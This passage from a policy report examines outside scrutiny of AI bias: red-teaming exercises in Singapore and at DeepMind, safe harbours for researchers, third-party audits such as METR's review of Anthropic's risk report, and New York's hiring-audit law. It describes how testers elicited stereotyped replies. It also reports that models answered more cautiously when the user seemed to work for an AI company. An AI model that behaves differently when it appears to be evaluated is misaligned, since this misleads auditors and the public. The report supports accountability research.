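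The 2024 exercise came closer to testing a developer's own assessment. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the organisers asked participants to find flaws missing from the model card. The developer may have known about such a flaw and left it out, but the exercise at least compared what the developer published with what outsiders found.

### Singapore's multicultural challenge

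Most red-teaming has focused on prejudices familiar in North America and Western Europe. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran an exercise on stereotypes in Asia. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes an in-person event for 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online.

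The experts first met in workshops to list the stereotypes they expected and vote on their country's most pressing kinds of bias. India chose caste, South Korea chose physical appearance, and Vietnam chose age, because prejudice there tends to favour older people. The experts then tested versions of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and AI Singapore's SEA-LION, in English and eight other languages. Each country tested three of the four models without knowing which they were. IMDA told participants to behave like ordinary users rather than hackers.

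One participant asked a model to write a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drinker an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. A rater who didn't know Singapore's ethnic stereotypes might see nothing wrong with the reply.

At the in-person event, participants flagged 2,209 replies, and annotators accepted 1,335 of them as biased. The first two columns of figures in the table are calculated from IMDA's counts.

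| Kind of bias | Share of all flagged replies | Share of all accepted replies | Flagged replies accepted, English | Flagged replies accepted, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25.8% | 26.1% | 47.2% | 69.6% |
| Geography or national identity | 23.1% | 22.6% | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 22.9% | 22.8% | 55.6% | 63.8% |
| Social class | 19.3% | 19.0% | 46.2% | 66.2% |
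| Specific to one country | 9.0% | 9.5% | 44.3% | 77.3% |

Gender bias accounted for the largest share of both the replies that participants flagged and the faults that were accepted, and the two sets of shares are almost identical across categories. The ranking of accepted faults therefore mostly shows what participants looked for, although IMDA suggests that such figures could help developers decide what to fix.

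The acceptance rates also don't show how often the models were biased, because they leave out replies that nobody flagged. IMDA's 49% success rate in English, for example, means that annotators agreed with about half of the participants' complaints.

The rate was higher in the other languages, at 67%, which IMDA takes as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English. That is plausible, but IMDA's own staff scored the English replies, while an annotator appointed for each country scored the rest and may have recognised more local stereotypes.

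Some accepted faults are also debatable. A Vietnamese user said that her director had refused to promote her because she was a woman, and asked why people think that way. The model answered that some people may be prejudiced because women often look after children. The participant complained that this answer justified the prejudice, but it could equally be read as describing it. IMDA acknowledges that annotators struggled with borderline cases and disliked having to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful".

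### STAR and the choice of judges

If judges recognise stereotypes about their own group more readily, organisers could match them to the group that a conversation targets. *STAR* ("SocioTechnical Approach to Red teaming"; Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) tested this at Google DeepMind. The company paid outsiders to take part and set the conditions, so in this report's terms the exercise was closer to a second-party assessment than an independent one.

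STAR gives each participant a randomly generated assignment that specifies a rule to test and a kind of use, such as looking up information. For hate speech and stereotypes, the assignment also specifies a group defined by race, gender or both. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a model in English.

These assignments kept people on the subject. Weidinger and colleagues sorted samples of conversations from several exercises by theme. They counted about 51% of STAR's conversations under racism, gender bias or hatred of a group, compared with 15% in an earlier exercise by Anthropic and 7% at DEF CON. They attribute the difference to the other exercises' more open-ended instructions, but DEF CON's organisers had also chosen many topics unrelated to bias.

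Two judges from the targeted group rate each conversation on a four-point scale, from the model definitely breaking the rule to definitely not breaking it, and explain their ratings. If the ratings are at least two points apart, a third judge from the group reads the conversation and both explanations, then rates it and explains why. STAR keeps all three ratings, so a dissenting view and the reasons for it stay on record.

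This arbitration misses some of the closest cases. If one judge thinks the model probably broke the rule and the other thinks it probably didn't, their verdicts conflict but their ratings are only one point apart, so nobody arbitrates. Weidinger and colleagues found the arbitrators' reasoning thoughtful, but they did not test whether arbitration made the final labels more accurate.

People outside the targeted group also judged some conversations, to measure the effect of matching. Members of the group said the model had broken the hate speech rule 50% of the time, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

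The paper reports the combined result inconsistently, giving 45% for group members but both 30% and 39% for outsiders. Outsiders' rate was 41% for each rule separately, so their combined rate should also be about 41%. The true gap is therefore probably around 4 to 6 percentage points, not 15. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the conversations, because only 17% of them were judged by both group members and outsiders.

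Group members objected more often than outsiders to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders objected more often when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudice. Outsiders also seemed more reassured by refusals and disclaimers, so a developer that used only outsiders might train a model to add disclaimers to stereotypes instead of avoiding them.

However, matching made no significant difference to the people trying to provoke the model. An outsider may be able to elicit a stereotype about a group without recognising every reply that contains one. If organisers can recruit only a few people from a small group, they should probably ask those recruits to judge conversations with the model rather than conduct them.

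Random assignment also let Weidinger and colleagues compare groups. They found no significant difference between races or between genders taken separately, but the model was more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about some combinations of the two, including some groups of non-White women. But the researchers couldn't recruit as many nonbinary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as they wanted, and they didn't target groups defined by disability, age, religion or sexual orientation.

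### The case for outside red-teaming, and its limits

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argues that outside evaluators offer a scale and diversity that no company's staff can match. Singapore's exercise supports the point about diversity. BBQ, the bias benchmark in Anthropic's system card, has no category for caste or for prejudice between regions of the same country, but participants found examples of regional prejudice in many of the countries. A developer that relied on BBQ would not have measured this prejudice, though it may have known about it.

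A single faulty reply doesn't show how common the fault is. The model that wrote the prisoners' conversation had to match three names with three crimes, so it would have produced the stereotyped arrangement one time in six by chance, which makes one reply weak evidence. If the developer repeated the request 20 times, chance would produce that arrangement eight or more times with a probability of only about 1%, so such a result would be hard to explain by chance. Collecting many replies to each of a set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention can measure a fault in this way.

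Even that measurement wouldn't show how many users encounter the stereotype, because nobody knows how often people make such requests. Weidinger and colleagues also looked at conversations that real users had flagged as undesirable, although users' complaints reveal little about harms that people can't see. The flagged conversations mostly concerned advice, computer code and refusals, and no red-teaming exercise fully overlapped with them.

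The results also depend on who takes part. Some participants at DEF CON came from Tulsa with a group called Black Tech Street. *AI is biased. The White House is working with hackers* (Shivaram, 2023) describes one of them, the head of a technology company, as elated when she got a model to produce blatant racism. Without deliberate recruitment, a hacking convention might attract few people looking for that fault.

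Singapore's organisers recruited more systematically, but they had only about six experts for each country, including India. The workshops discussed disability and sexual orientation, but no country voted either into its top three, so neither became a main category. Participants could still raise them under an open heading, but with less guidance. A vote on which harms to test can leave out a small group's concerns, much as a vote on whether a reply is harmful can.

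Repeated rounds with different people could reduce this problem, and IMDA says India is considering an exercise that would cover more regions and languages. But unless a new round repeats some of the old tests, it can't show whether a model has improved. IMDA recruited more than 80 people from 14 countries for its next challenge, described in its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). That challenge tested whether apps leaked confidential data, so the results can't show whether stereotypes have become less common.

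The 2026 exercise showed why repairs are hard to check. Given the same request, an app could protect its data one time and reveal it another. Bias can be just as intermittent. If a model still produces a stereotype in one reply out of ten after a repair, a single retest has a 90% chance of missing it. A tester would need 29 clean replies in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

### Reporting faults

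The White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) says that the organisers of DEF CON 2023 planned to give the companies the data afterwards so that the companies could improve their models. IMDA likewise recommends changes to developers but doesn't require any. A developer can therefore decide that a fault is too minor to fix, or that it isn't a fault. If the incentive argument is right, developers will be slowest to fix harms that don't affect their customers.

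Publishing faults makes them harder to ignore, as the improvements after *Gender Shades* suggest. DEF CON's organisers released the conversations from their event, and IMDA plans to build a public test from those collected in Singapore. But a developer can train its model on published prompts, which may raise the model's score without making it less biased elsewhere. Organisers could withhold some prompts for retesting.

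Outsiders who find a fault on their own often don't know whom to tell. Speakers at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) explained that software security has established procedures for this, but AI has few. Reporting is difficult partly because a fault in a model can affect every company that builds on it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues add that models from different developers may share the same fault, and they recommend a system for sending reports to everyone who may need to act.

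At the workshop, Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face presented a proposal called coordinated flaw disclosure. It includes a fuller model card, automated checks of reported flaws and a process for settling disputes. Dispute resolution is especially important for social harms because they are harder to demonstrate than a security flaw such as a leaked password. A developer can always reply that a stereotype is accurate, harmless or what the user asked for. An adjudicator would decide such disputes instead of the developer, though someone would still have to choose the adjudicator.

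### Safe harbours

Outsiders may also avoid testing because they fear the developer's response. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examined the policies of seven developers and found that their terms of service prohibited much of this research. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. It withholds most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge how common or justified the suspensions were.

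A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers. Longpre and colleagues propose two kinds:

- **Legal:** the developer promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, for example under US laws against hacking.
- **Technical:** the developer promises not to penalise their accounts, and offers an appeal if it suspends one by mistake.

In return, researchers would report faults promptly, respect users' privacy and keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Longpre and colleagues argue that malicious users couldn't gain protection just by claiming to be researchers, because it would depend on their conduct, and universities or non-profits could vet applicants. Protection from criminal prosecution would require government action, since a company's promise can't provide it.

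In 2024, existing protections for researchers mostly covered security research, such as finding ways into other people's accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its policy to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, although Longpre and colleagues thought the policy's scope was still unclear.

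In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs fault-reporting programmes for other firms, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that choose to adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith research, to waive some of their terms of service and to support researchers if someone else sues them, according to HackerOne (2026). HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer in the announcement but doesn't say that Anthropic has adopted the new terms.

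It is unclear how far this protects research on bias. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* lists "unintended outputs" as something researchers may test, which could well include stereotypes, but it doesn't mention bias or discrimination. At the Stanford workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued that the law should name these harms explicitly, so researchers don't have to rely on protections written for security.

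Rewards for reporting faults also favour security. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a programme that pays for reports of safety problems, such as an attacker taking control of a user's AI agent, but does not list bias among them. OpenAI may reward other reports case by case if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Reports that a model tends to describe women as less ambitious would probably have difficulty qualifying, because the tendency may have no single cause that an engineer could fix.

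CyberScoop reports that OpenAI also has a network of outside red-teamers, some of whom may contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI selects the members and commissions their work, so this is a second-party arrangement.

Safe harbours are most useful for products that anyone can use, such as chatbots. They would be less useful to someone testing a hiring screener, because a promise not to sue doesn't give the tester a copy of the software or the records of the people it rejected.

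## Third-party audits

Outsiders usually need a developer's cooperation to examine its software and records. Whether an audit corrects the developer's errors depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, who sets the scope, what the auditor may see, who may publish the findings, and who must act on them.

### Who chooses and pays

An auditor who hopes for more work from a client has a reason to please that client. Auditors described as "third-party" can have this incentive too, because people use the term loosely. Raji and colleagues, in *Outsider Oversight*, apply it to the human rights assessment of Facebook in Myanmar, although Facebook hired the consultants.

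The best evidence on how much it matters who pays the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must submit a yearly environmental audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happened when plants stopped choosing and paying their own auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Under the old rules, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, well below the estimated cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them.

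The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 240 plants kept the old system, while 233 randomly chosen plants had a new one:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
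4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. At those plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that the plant met the legal standard. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, reduced their pollution.

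Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat visits, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still attract business. The three-year limit was already in force, so making companies change auditors regularly is evidently not enough.

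### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. The closest match in AI is probably the hiring audit, which also has a numerical threshold. A second auditor with the same applicants' records should calculate the same impact ratio. Auditors in Gujarat tended to report readings just below the legal limit, so a cluster of hiring audits with ratios just above 0.8 would be suspicious. A developer that adjusts its models until they pass would produce the same pattern, however, so the cluster wouldn't prove dishonesty.

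Demeaning portrayal is much harder to re-check. Two honest auditors can disagree about whether a reply contains a stereotype, and a bonus for matching the second auditor would encourage the first to guess the conventional answer instead of reporting an unusual concern. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI is premature when companies don't make standardised claims that anyone can verify. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where methods are less settled than for hiring, but her objection applies to many social harms too.

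Random checks also work better when each auditor does many small jobs. At Gujarat's 20% rate, an auditor who falsified ten readings had an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked. An auditor who conducts two large AI audits a year would have only a 36% chance of a recheck that year, so a regulator would need to check a larger share of audits.

The new system addressed dishonesty, but an honest AI auditor can still miss a harm because the contract excludes it or because nobody knows how to measure it. Central payment would not help with either problem.

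### Who pays for AI evaluations now

In 2026, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran and funded them. Developers ran 68% themselves, and others ran the remaining 166 or so. The same few outside evaluators appeared in different developers' cards, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate. Most of the funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

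The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss some payments. It also leaves out work that system cards don't cite, such as the study of Pymetrics' job-level records. If most evaluators rely on the same few funders, harms that don't interest those funders may get little attention, even where no developer is paying.

Accepting a developer's money isn't necessarily improper, and disclosure lets readers take it into account. Epoch AI's *Support us* page, where the research group discloses its clients, lists work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including developing a mathematics benchmark for OpenAI. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that outside evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for their own work, covering access to models, pay that depends on results, and when evaluators should withdraw because of a conflict of interest.

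*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes an arrangement closer to Gujarat's central fund, in which a separately governed administrator would collect the money and pay evaluators as they reached agreed milestones. The administrator wouldn't see their findings, which might threaten its impartiality. This would stop companies from rewarding favorable findings, but unlike Gujarat's system in its second year, it wouldn't reward accuracy. A separate body could check evaluators' accuracy and give the administrator only a score.

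### What the auditor may see

Diakopoulos describes the ability to send a system inputs and examine its outputs as the minimum for an audit. More useful audits may also need the model's parameters and code, its training data, or information about how people use it. An auditor who wants to check the developer's own assessment needs internal test results as well. Each kind of access can reveal different social harms:

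| Access | Harms it can reveal | Harms it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the system | Stereotyped replies, different scores for matched applications, worse transcription of some accents | Gaps among real applicants, repeated rejection by many employers |
| Internals, data and records | Personal data used without consent, biased proxies, low pass rates for one group in one job | Effects that nobody recorded, such as months without work |
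| Internal assessments and staff | Groups that nobody tested, bad results left out of a system card, warnings that managers overruled | Harms that nobody inside the company noticed |

Querying a model can be enough to test for demeaning portrayal, because the harm is in the output. But a model might treat auditors differently from other people. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt describes tests by his non-profit laboratory, Transluce, that kept the task the same but varied who the user appeared to be. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an auditor looking for stereotypes should probably write like an ordinary user.

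Access to a model's parameters matters most when other companies can modify it. Diakopoulos gives the example of checking whether further training would weaken a model's safeguards. A model that refuses to write racist material might stop refusing after a customer retrains it, and querying the original version wouldn't show this.

Auditors checking for unfair allocation usually learn more from records than from a model's parameters. The parameters of a hiring model, for example, don't show who applied for which job. Working conditions have even less to do with the model itself, and auditing them would require contracts and pay records for the people who label data.

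Only access to a developer's internal assessments directly shows whether it underestimated a harm or knew about it and did not disclose it. The results of Pymetrics' yearly rechecks, for example, could show what its staff knew. But documents may not be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

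### Who sets the scope

An audit can miss relevant harms even when the auditor has good access. Raji and colleagues cite Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claimed that, by a civil liberties group's method, it was "100% accurate across all demographic groups". Even if that was true, it had no bearing on the lawsuits against the company, which concerned how it obtained pictures of people's faces. The 2021 audit of Pymetrics had a similar limit, because the auditors had agreed to leave out intersectional groups.

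A developer that sets the scope of an audit tends to choose the harms that its customers or regulators care about. Raji and colleagues give the example of police software, whose makers listen more to the police than to the people being policed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reasonably says that third-party assessments can bring expertise and complement internal safety work "in appropriate contexts". But if developers decide which contexts are appropriate, they can leave out those where their own assessments are most likely to be wrong.

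Outside work on the most advanced models is also narrow in scope. Brundage and colleagues found that it mostly concerns what models can do rather than how companies are run. The private evaluators they name include METR and SecureBio, which are better known for work on catastrophic risks than on discrimination. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the civil liberties organisation CDT, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public.

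### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report that included a discussion of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report. This is the clearest recent example of an outsider checking a developer's assessment rather than just its model. The review wasn't about social harms, but an auditor could check an assessment of bias in much the same way.

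METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews, read a private version of the risk report, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave the team free use of its models for the work.

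The two versions of the report differed in tone. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

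The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, especially as METR thought the true rate of improvement could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It matters more that the public wording left out an uncertainty Anthropic had acknowledged in private. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

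The published results looked better than the internal ones, as the liability argument predicts. This is only one case, and the two versions didn't contradict each other, but nobody could have found the difference by testing the model. An auditor of a hiring tool could likewise compare a published average with the job-level results behind it.

### Who may publish

METR could publish its conclusions but not all of its reasons. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to tell readers when a redaction mattered, but not what it removed. Brinsa reports that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

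METR's earlier agreements with Anthropic gave the company more control over the text. In September, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could edit the draft before METR approved the final wording. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers another part of the August report. The reviewers worked only from the internal version, and Anthropic could veto publication. The company redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, a veto can make reviewers more cautious even if the company never uses it.

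Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents access for outsiders as a way to be accountable for information the company can't release because it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users. This argument is fair for training secrets but weaker for social harms, because a table of pass rates by race and job would rarely help a competitor build a better model. Companies might need to leave very small groups out of such a table to protect people's privacy.

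Legal confidentiality may be the bigger obstacle. Krywko reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that evaluators should be free to publish, but that the company could redact information that was proprietary, security-sensitive or legally privileged, though not findings that were merely unfavourable. If a developer's lawyers commission a test for discrimination, however, the results may be privileged, so the exception for privileged information could cover the findings the developer has most reason to hide. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

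Companies can also shape how the public learns about an audit. Raji and colleagues warn that a company can distort hired consultants' work if it controls publication, and cite the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue as an example. An auditor with the right to publish a separate account can correct a misleading press release.

### Who must act

Diakopoulos argues that audits don't produce accountability by themselves, because they only supply information that someone else has to use. In Gujarat, the regulator could use it to fine a plant, close it or have its electricity cut off. Under the old system, the regulator had barely looked at the audits because it didn't trust them. Better auditing worked partly because it gave useful evidence to a regulator that already had the power to act.

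A developer may respond to an audit without being forced to. Earlier in 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk was very low, but found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. In a later update, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version as discussed in its review. Audits should correct self-assessments in this way, but here the correction depended on Anthropic's willingness to accept the criticism.

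If the incentive argument is right, developers will probably be less willing to make expensive corrections. Rewriting a report costs little, but withdrawing a screener that dozens of employers use could cost a great deal. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The next section covers laws that give outsiders firmer powers.

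### Evaluators outside rich countries

Even an evaluator who takes no money from developers may depend on someone else's computers, models and rules. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between authority over the design of an evaluation (who decides what counts as harm and how to score it) and authority over infrastructure (who controls the computing power, data, funding and access to models). Its framework also covers the terms on which evaluators get access, whether their resources are adequate, and whether they can publish and repeat their work without anyone's approval.

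Adan and colleagues applied this framework to twelve projects from 2022 to 2025 that evaluated AI in African settings or languages. Only two, a Ugandan study of speech recognition and a South African study of how well models identify sentiment in text, gave African evaluators a high degree of independence. In both, Africans controlled the design and the infrastructure. Where they controlled only the design, independence was at most partial. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

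Money for computers wouldn't solve the whole problem. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for one study of AI for fetal ultrasound, but no African institution designed the evaluation or analysed the results. The study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, so expensive hardware wasn't the barrier.

Kenya's government-backed AI safety institute had a similar role in two international testing exercises in 2025. In the first, its staff labelled and analysed replies in Kiswahili, while Singapore ran the tests. In the second, they also wrote new tests about fraud and phishing, but the lead institutes controlled the scoring. There is no record that Kenya's staff ran any models in the second exercise. There is no record that Canada ran models either, so national income doesn't fully explain the division of work. Both countries may have chosen their roles, and the published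 reports may omit some of their work.

In the second exercise, the AI models that judged the replies were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, so none could check the judging in Telugu or Hindi. Adan and colleagues can't show that a different division of work would have prevented the errors. But the people best placed to notice them had the least control over the scoring, which is a good reason to let local evaluators lead at least part of an exercise. None of the twelve projects had documented access to a proprietary model before its release, so any harm they found would already have reached users.

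### Capture and false assurance

Auditors may come to see things as the company does, even if it doesn't pay them. Chiodo worries that evaluators who work beside a company's staff and drink with them on Fridays will find it hard to criticise them. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that they might not meet the independence rules for accountants.

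The Gujarat result is only partly reassuring. Better incentives can make the same audit firms more truthful, but those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant and had little time to form relationships with its staff. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and still disagreed with it in public, which counts against complete capture. METR also doesn't depend on Anthropic financially, since it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But a published disagreement doesn't show whether a reviewer with less contact with the company would have been harsher.

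A weak audit can also do harm by making people less careful. Suppose 30 of 100 hiring tools treat some group badly, and an audit that looks only at overall pass rates catches 10 of them and approves every other tool. Then 20 of the 90 approved tools are still harmful, so the audit has reduced the risk only from 30% to 22%. But an employer who sees a certificate may assume that the risk is close to zero and stop checking.

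Evaluators can't always prevent this misunderstanding. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that people were confused about its role and that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. A certificate that named the groups, jobs and harms the auditor hadn't tested would be harder to misread.

### Expertise and shared blind spots

There may not be enough good auditors. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. METR spent eleven weeks on one question at one company. Random assignment would also be difficult with so few evaluators. Gujarat, by contrast, had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more volunteered than it needed.

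The shortage of qualified auditors is probably less severe for some social harms. Someone who can calculate selection rates and test whether a gap between groups is due to chance can do much of a hiring audit, given the right records. Judging whether a reply demeans a caste or religious minority requires different knowledge, which members of that group are more likely to have than machine learning engineers.

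Independent experts can also overlook the same harms as developers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, regularly tested companies' facial recognition software. Raji and colleagues report that the agency didn't measure differences between demographic groups until 2019, after the *Gender Shades* audit. For years, it therefore missed that some programs were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. The agency had the software and didn't need to please the companies, so it could have found the problem earlier by breaking down its results by race.

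## Laws that require assessment or audit

A law can require an audit that a company would rather avoid. But the law will correct the company's errors only if the company can't easily exempt itself, somebody checks that it complies, and a bad result has consequences.

### New York City's Local Law 144

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use software to screen people for jobs or promotions. Each year, they must hire an independent auditor to check the software for bias, and they must publish a summary of the results on their website. They must also tell candidates that they use the software.

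The auditor calculates impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for each combination of the two. The law thus covers the intersectional groups that the 2021 audit of Pymetrics left out. It doesn't cover age or disability. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) cites research that attributes such gaps partly to industry lobbying.

If the software scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can hide a gap at the employer's actual cut-off because, as in the earlier example, the ratio between those shares can be much lower at a higher cut-off.

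The law sets no minimum ratio that the software must meet. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that it imposes no obligations on an employer whose audit finds a disparity. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

### The search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers in late 2023 and looked for the documents that the law requires. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They found audit reports from 18 of 391 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

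This doesn't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used screening software, and others may have sent notices only to applicants, and the students didn't apply. The sample also consisted mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of less educated workers.

The larger problem is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only if the software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer does one of three things:

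- relies on the software's output alone
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way

Two employers could therefore use identical software but have different obligations, because one says that its recruiters give the score slightly less weight. An outsider can't check this without seeing how the recruiters work. When Consumer Reports, a non-profit that took part in the study, wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them, which may well have been true for some.

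Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has published nothing and outsiders cannot tell whether it is breaking the law. As in the disclosure model described earlier, this uncertainty makes it easier for employers to withhold bad results. The city could reduce it by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses screening software and how much weight it gives the scores.

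Some evidence suggests that employers withhold bad results. In interviews for a related study, several auditors said that clients had paid for audits of software covered by the law and then declined to publish the results. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with impact ratios below 0.8 in two categories, although the employer may have stopped using the software in the city.

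Withholding a report can be a rational choice for an employer, because the law's penalties are too weak to ensure that employers publish evidence that could be used against them. A violation that lasts a year could lead to fines of up to $547,500, but publishing a ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a more expensive discrimination case. If an employer thinks it has a 1% chance of paying the full fine, the expected fine is only $5,475.

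### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024, they had 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations, including about 2% of the Fortune 500.

In the earlier study, Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. These findings are closer than they look because the first counts ratios and the second counts audits, and one audit can report up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio had an independent 9 in 386 chance of falling below 0.8, about 42% of audits reporting all 23 would include at least one low ratio. Neither finding measures how much of the software on the market treats some group badly. None of the low ratios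 that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparing men and women alone.

Several features of the audits make their results hard to trust.

**Missing demographic data.** In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and another *x* applicants did not state their race. If all *x* belonged to the group, its selection rate would lie between these limits:

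s ÷ (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

Suppose an employer selects 45 of 100 Black applicants and 50% of applicants from the group with the highest selection rate, so the impact ratio is 0.90. If another 40 applicants did not give their race and all of them were Black, the true ratio could be as low as 0.64 if none were selected, or as high as 1.21 if all were. Across the audits that reported how much data was missing, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.8 if the missing applicants all belonged to one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers instead assumed that missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

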